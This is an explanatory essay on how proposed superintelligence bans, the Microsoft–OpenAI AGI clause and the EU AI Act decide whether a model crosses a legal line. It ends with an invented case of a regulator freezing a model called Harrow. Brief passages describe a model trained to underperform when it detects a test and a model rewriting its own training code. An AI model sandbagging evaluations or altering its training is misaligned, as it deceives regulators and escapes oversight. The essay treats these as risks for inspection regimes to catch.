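The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the bill to Parliament in September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes a definition from his version that is almost the same as the one in ControlAI's draft, although other clauses may differ. ControlAI had also worked with Sobel on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes superintelligence in that amendment as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system that threatened only Britain could meet the bill's definition but not the amendment's.

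*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system only has to meet one. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

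The first of these is easier to meet than the charter's definition of AGI. A system only has to match humans, and a broad range of tasks may be far fewer than most tasks. The exam results that Musk collected for GPT-4 in 2024 would have been good evidence under this wording. Read literally, the bill might ban products that millions of people already use. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the same test as exceeding human cognitive ability, which would be harder to meet. Small differences in wording like this made Microsoft's contract hard to apply, and under the bill they could decide whether someone goes to prison.

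| Proposal | What makes a system superintelligent | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | It significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Nobody named |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | It could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | A technical body overseen by the United States and China |
| UK bill (ControlAI) | It could seriously damage national security by overcoming the authorities | The Home Secretary, with courts deciding criminal cases |
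| US bill (Sanders and Casar) | It matches humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | A new federal agency |

### Who would decide

The *Statement* calls for a law rather than drafting one, so it can reasonably leave open who decides whether its two conditions for lifting the ban have been met, but a law with those conditions would need to specify this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that promoted the *Statement*, published a US poll in which 64 percent of people wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. If a later poll found 64 percent in favour of building it, developers would call that strong public support, and opponents would point to the other 36 percent.

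Scher and colleagues would give the technical decisions to a new international body. A council above it, initially consisting of the United States and China, would oversee the body, and either country could veto the body's decisions. The treaty would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved them in writing.

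If the inspectors disagree, the training does not happen, which is the cautious outcome. But limits cannot be tightened if the two governments disagree. In an emergency, the director of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

In ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary could order a company to suspend an activity, or give it an emergency direction even if it had broken no law. A jury might eventually have to decide whether a defendant had tried to build superintelligence or had recklessly risked it. Sanders and Casar would create a cabinet-level agency and a board of AI experts that would advise it but not make the final decision. A president can normally dismiss cabinet members, so one who disliked the ban could replace the agency's head with someone unlikely to enforce it.

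### Four possible lessons from the contract

**A vague definition shifts power to whoever decides whether it has been met.** In the 2019 agreement, "most economically valuable work" had several defensible meanings, so a court would probably have accepted whichever one OpenAI's directors chose in good faith. The UK draft would give a minister similar discretion. A suspension notice requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law or is likely to, and that the activity carries "a material risk of contributing to the development of an ASI system". A worried Home Secretary could apply those words to much ordinary AI research, while one trying to attract investment might never apply them.

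But OpenAI's board had this power only on paper. In November 2023 it replaced its chief executive and had to reverse the decision within a week. *Harvard Law Review*'s *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes this to "superstakeholders", the suppliers and employees who have a large stake in a start-up's future profits. OpenAI had shielded its directors from ordinary shareholders, but it still needed Microsoft's computers and its own staff.

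If a law's wording is vague, whoever applies it must decide what it means, so it matters who can put pressure on them. A regulator with secure funding and directors whom a minister cannot easily dismiss would be better able to resist pressure than OpenAI's board. In Scher and colleagues' proposal, the director serves a four-year term but the council can recall them, so the United States and China could together remove the person who checks on their AI projects.

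Precise wording also has risks, as the Johnson & Johnson case showed. A ban that named a particular test could become useless if developers stopped using that test.

**People do not trust a judge who has a stake in the answer.** Nadella dismissed the idea of OpenAI certifying its own AGI, and eight months later the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to approve any declaration. This evidence is limited, because Microsoft would have lost the same money if a neutral judge had found that AGI existed, so its hostility to a declaration may have had little to do with who made it. Since the panel never examined anything, nobody knows whether Microsoft would have accepted its decision.

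Scher and colleagues also leave decisions to parties with a stake in the outcome. They expect the United States and China to distrust each other, so they give each a veto and let each verify the other's compliance independently. Suspicious rivals may examine a data centre more carefully than a neutral official would. The arrangement works less well if both governments want the same thing, such as to let their own laboratories exceed the limit.

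A narrower point still holds, which is that when someone with a stake in the outcome makes the decision, the losing side has a ready argument against it. Governments would have this problem too. The UK bill would bind the Crown, so a state laboratory could not lawfully build superintelligence. But the Home Secretary would have to suspend a project run by other ministers, perhaps one that the prime minister considered vital to national defence. A decision by an independent prosecutor or inspectorate would be more convincing in that case.

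**A measurable proxy may serve another purpose.** In the 2023 profit test, for example, the figure of about $100 billion was the sum OpenAI owed its earliest investors. The companies seem to have chosen it from the beginning to protect those investors. If so, it was never a measure of intelligence.

The objection is persuasive, so the contract is weak evidence that a good proxy will become a bad one. It is better evidence that lawmakers should find out who gains from a proposed limit. Scher and colleagues report that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Under their treaty, people could keep using those models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations. A company that already owned a strong model could keep selling it, while a newcomer using the same methods could not lawfully train an equal one. The established company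 would have a commercial reason to defend the limit, even if scientists concluded that it was too low.

The proposals also set different thresholds for training compute. The treaty would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by Congress Docket. The rules have different purposes, so their thresholds need not match, but with a hundredfold gap, companies and governments have a lot to bargain over.

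Computing power is also a weak proxy because the same amount of it produces more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after two years a developer could stay within a limit of 10²⁴ operations and train a model that would have taken nine times as many at the start. The treaty tries to prevent this by also restricting research into better methods, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

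**Parties drop a trigger when its uncertainty becomes too burdensome.** In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates and a cap on payments. Both said they wanted predictability, but the best-supported explanation for the new agreement is that OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon, which it would have wanted even with a perfect definition of AGI.

The same objection applies to the clause's whole history. Microsoft accepted the clause when it was behind in AI, then won better terms in 2023 and 2025, when OpenAI needed its money and later its approval to restructure. By 2026 OpenAI had other investors and more freedom to refuse. On this view, the clause failed because the balance of power changed, and better drafting would have made no difference.

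Bargaining power explains who gained from each change, and this is the most serious challenge to drawing any lesson from the case. But it does not fully explain why the companies then wrote the result in dates and sums of money. They could have kept a smaller AGI clause for OpenAI's remaining payments, and they chose not to. Uncertainty about timing probably mattered as well, since Altman had already told CNBC that OpenAI avoided such terms in new deals because AGI seemed near.

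Two companies cannot negotiate away a statute, but a legislature can repeal it and a government can leave a treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day weigh the danger of a secret project building superintelligence against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves. Uncertainty about whether a rival was complying could then end the prohibition, even if everyone understood the definition.

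### Where the analogy breaks

OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, but a ban would give developers a reason to deny that they had built superintelligence. For example, OpenAI advertised the near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score that Astra achieved with the company's memory features. Under a ban, it would have good reason to cite Astra's much lower score with the Standard harness and to argue that the memory features were not part of the model.

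A developer could go further and train a model to do badly on dangerous tasks whenever it seemed to be in a test. The developer could also avoid running tests whose results might incriminate it. ControlAI's draft partly addresses this by letting inspectors test a system without the developer watching. The inspectors could also forbid the developer to keep a copy of the questions, which would make it harder to prepare the model for the next inspection.

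Severe penalties give people a stronger reason to hide violations. The UK draft allows life imprisonment for building superintelligence, and the US bill allows up to 20 years. An engineer who discovers that a model has become far more capable than anyone intended might keep quiet. To address this, ControlAI proposes a self-reporting scheme for people who took the required precautions but still had an accident. It is hard to say whether anyone would trust the scheme when they could face a life sentence.

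A ban would also discourage companies from boasting about their AI systems. Much of what the public knows about these systems comes from companies that want to impress customers and investors. If a claim of human-level ability could start a criminal investigation, companies would claim less, and regulators would lose a useful source of information.

Microsoft was well placed to object because it had lawyers, money, a signed contract, access to OpenAI's models and billions of dollars at risk. Members of the public may have more to lose from superintelligence, but they usually have none of those advantages. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains, typically only the directors or the state attorney general can sue to enforce the duties of a nonprofit such as OpenAI's.

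Anthropic, to take another example, created a trust to choose a majority of its directors and keep the company to its mission. Anthropic's lawyers say that the company and large groups of its stockholders can sue the trustees. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter points out that stockholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but presumably not trustees who permitted an unsafe strategy that made them money.

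A statute could give citizens or independent researchers the right to ask a court to order an investigation. ControlAI's draft protects whistleblowers but contains no such right. The public can also object by voting, which is slower and has not yet produced a ban. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support Sobel's bill but were exploring narrower measures. The Sanders bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times.

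The AGI clause and a ban on superintelligence probably differ most in timing. The clause would have changed the companies' rights after OpenAI had built AGI, but a ban has to apply before superintelligence exists, because its main purpose is to prevent it from being built. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. They accurately call computation "an available proxy".

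ControlAI's draft tries to act early by restricting what it calls precursors, which include computing power and four skills: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. The draft would also make it a crime to pursue AI systems that do AI research with little human direction. OpenAI's plan for an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 would probably fall under that offence if a substantial part of the work took place in the UK.

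Acting early therefore means prohibiting work that is now legal and openly pursued by companies. Some of that work would never have led to superintelligence, and after a successful ban nobody could prove which part would have. Microsoft and OpenAI never faced this problem, because their clause did not forbid OpenAI to build anything.

### The EU's procedure for models with systemic risk

The European Union already has a public procedure for deciding whether a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, belongs in a more dangerous class. Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, such a model presents systemic risk if technical tests show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold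 lawmakers adopted in 2024.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. It can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. It has to show that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk despite its high capabilities (EY, 2025). The Commission then decides whether the argument is good enough.

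The Commission can also designate a model as belonging to the class without a notification, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. This covers models whose developers don't notify the Commission and models that become powerful with relatively little computation. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. An assessor could therefore consider memory features like those that raised Astra's score, at least if they count as tools.

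The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation, but only with new and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy.

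This arrangement avoids several weaknesses of the October 2025 panel. Only OpenAI could start the panel's work, whereas in the EU three parties can draw attention to a model. The computation threshold settles most cases with little effort, and the developer, which has the evidence, must argue for an exception. The criteria in the Act and its annex are also public, while Microsoft and OpenAI kept their definition secret.

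The EU's rules are worked out in detail, but there is no established record of a contested decision under them. It is not clear whether the Commission has ever designated a model against its developer's wishes, or whether the scientific panel has issued an alert. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that the rules would apply from 2 August 2025 to models such as those of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral, which had a further year to comply.

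The consequences are also mild. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it, reduce its risks, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, but can keep training while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission is wrong, the company has done some unnecessary testing, and waiting six months for another decision is tolerable. The same presumption would meet much stronger resistance if it could shut down a product worth billions of dollars.

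### One model from notice to appeal

Tarn, an invented company, plans to train a model called Harrow with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Tarn operates in a country that prohibits AI able to overpower the state or destroy humanity. The country has an independent regulator and a panel of scientists, and its procedure borrows from the proposals and from the EU.

The regulator can investigate Harrow regardless of what Tarn thinks of the model. Tarn has to notify the regulator before training because the run will exceed 10²⁵ operations. It describes Harrow as a chemistry model and receives permission to begin. Two months later, a Tarn engineer reports through a protected channel that the half-trained model has started to rewrite its own training code and that the new code works better. The regulator opens a case, which it could also have done on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel. A court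 could also have ordered it to investigate at the request of outside researchers.

**Access to evidence.** Inspectors arrive the next day. They receive saved copies of the model from different stages of training, all the training code and data, and the company's internal messages about Harrow. They test the model on Tarn's computers without Tarn's staff watching, and they try it with the best tools a customer or a thief could add. They check whether it performs worse when it appears to recognise a test. Tarn has to provide the engineers and computing time, because a regulator that had to pay for them could afford few cases.

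**Burden of proof.** The regulator needs reasonable grounds to freeze the project, and the engineer's report provides them. After that, Tarn has to show that Harrow is on the permitted side of the line, because Tarn knows far more about the model than anyone else. The regulator names 12 dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a protected network without help, and Tarn must show that Harrow lacks them under the inspectors' conditions. It would be unfair to make Tarn prove that Harrow could never do something terrible, since no developer could prove this about any capable system.

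Prosecutors would have to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt to send one of Tarn's directors to prison, but much weaker evidence can justify stopping a training run for three months.

In the meantime, Tarn may not continue training Harrow, release it, move copies to another site or use it inside the company. The ban on internal use matters because a system that designs better AI can be dangerous even if it has no customers. Tarn can keep selling its older models, and it must preserve all records.

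**Time limit.** The inspectors have 30 days for their tests, and the regulator has to decide by day 90. If the freeze ended automatically on day 90, Tarn could withhold a document until day 91. If it continued automatically, the regulator could put off a hard decision indefinitely. The law therefore stops the clock while Tarn withholds evidence, and otherwise requires the regulator to ask a court for more time. ControlAI's draft limits an emergency direction to six months, renewable after a statement to Parliament, but sets no maximum for an ordinary suspension notice.

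**Appeal.** Four scientists on the panel think Harrow is below the line, and three are unsure. The regulator prohibits the model. Tarn appeals to a tribunal of two judges and a computer scientist, which has 60 days to decide. The tribunal can examine the test results as well as the procedure, whereas a court reviewing an expert determination mostly leaves the expert's answer alone. The freeze continues during the appeal. ControlAI's draft has no appeal clause, so a British company would probably have to ask for judicial review, in which a court considers whether the minister acted lawfully rather than whether the minister was right about the model.

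### The cost of a wrong answer

Suppose Harrow would have earned $6 billion a year. If it is harmless, the 90-day freeze costs about $1.5 billion, and a permanent ban costs Tarn and its customers $20 billion, including the value of any medicines that chemists would have found with its help. If Harrow is dangerous and the regulator permits it, the damage is $10 trillion, a very low figure for a catastrophe that might kill everyone.

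Suppose too that the scientists' best estimate is a 2 percent chance that Harrow is over the line. Permitting it has an expected cost of $200 billion, which is 2 percent of $10 trillion. Prohibiting it has an expected cost of $19.6 billion, which is 98 percent of $20 billion. The regulator should therefore prohibit the model, even though it is almost certainly harmless. With these figures, any chance above about 1 in 500 justifies prohibiting it.

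The calculation shows why Scher and colleagues favour low thresholds. But if the possible damage is human extinction and one gives it an enormous weight, almost any chance of it justifies a prohibition. The regulator would then have to ban every model that anyone could raise a doubt about, and the scientists' evidence would hardly matter. Companies might move to countries without a ban, where nobody would inspect their work. A workable law probably needs to require a minimum level of evidence for a permanent prohibition, however large the possible harm.

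Such a law could accept much weaker evidence for a temporary freeze, because most of the loss from a mistaken freeze is delay. That is true only if the model still exists when the mistake is discovered. The US bill would have the new agency supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, and the UK draft requires a court to order the destruction of forfeited models after a conviction, unless investigators need them as evidence. In Harrow's case, the regulator could seal one copy until the tribunal ruled. The regulator would have to protect that copy from theft in the meantime, but if Tarn won, it could resume training within days.
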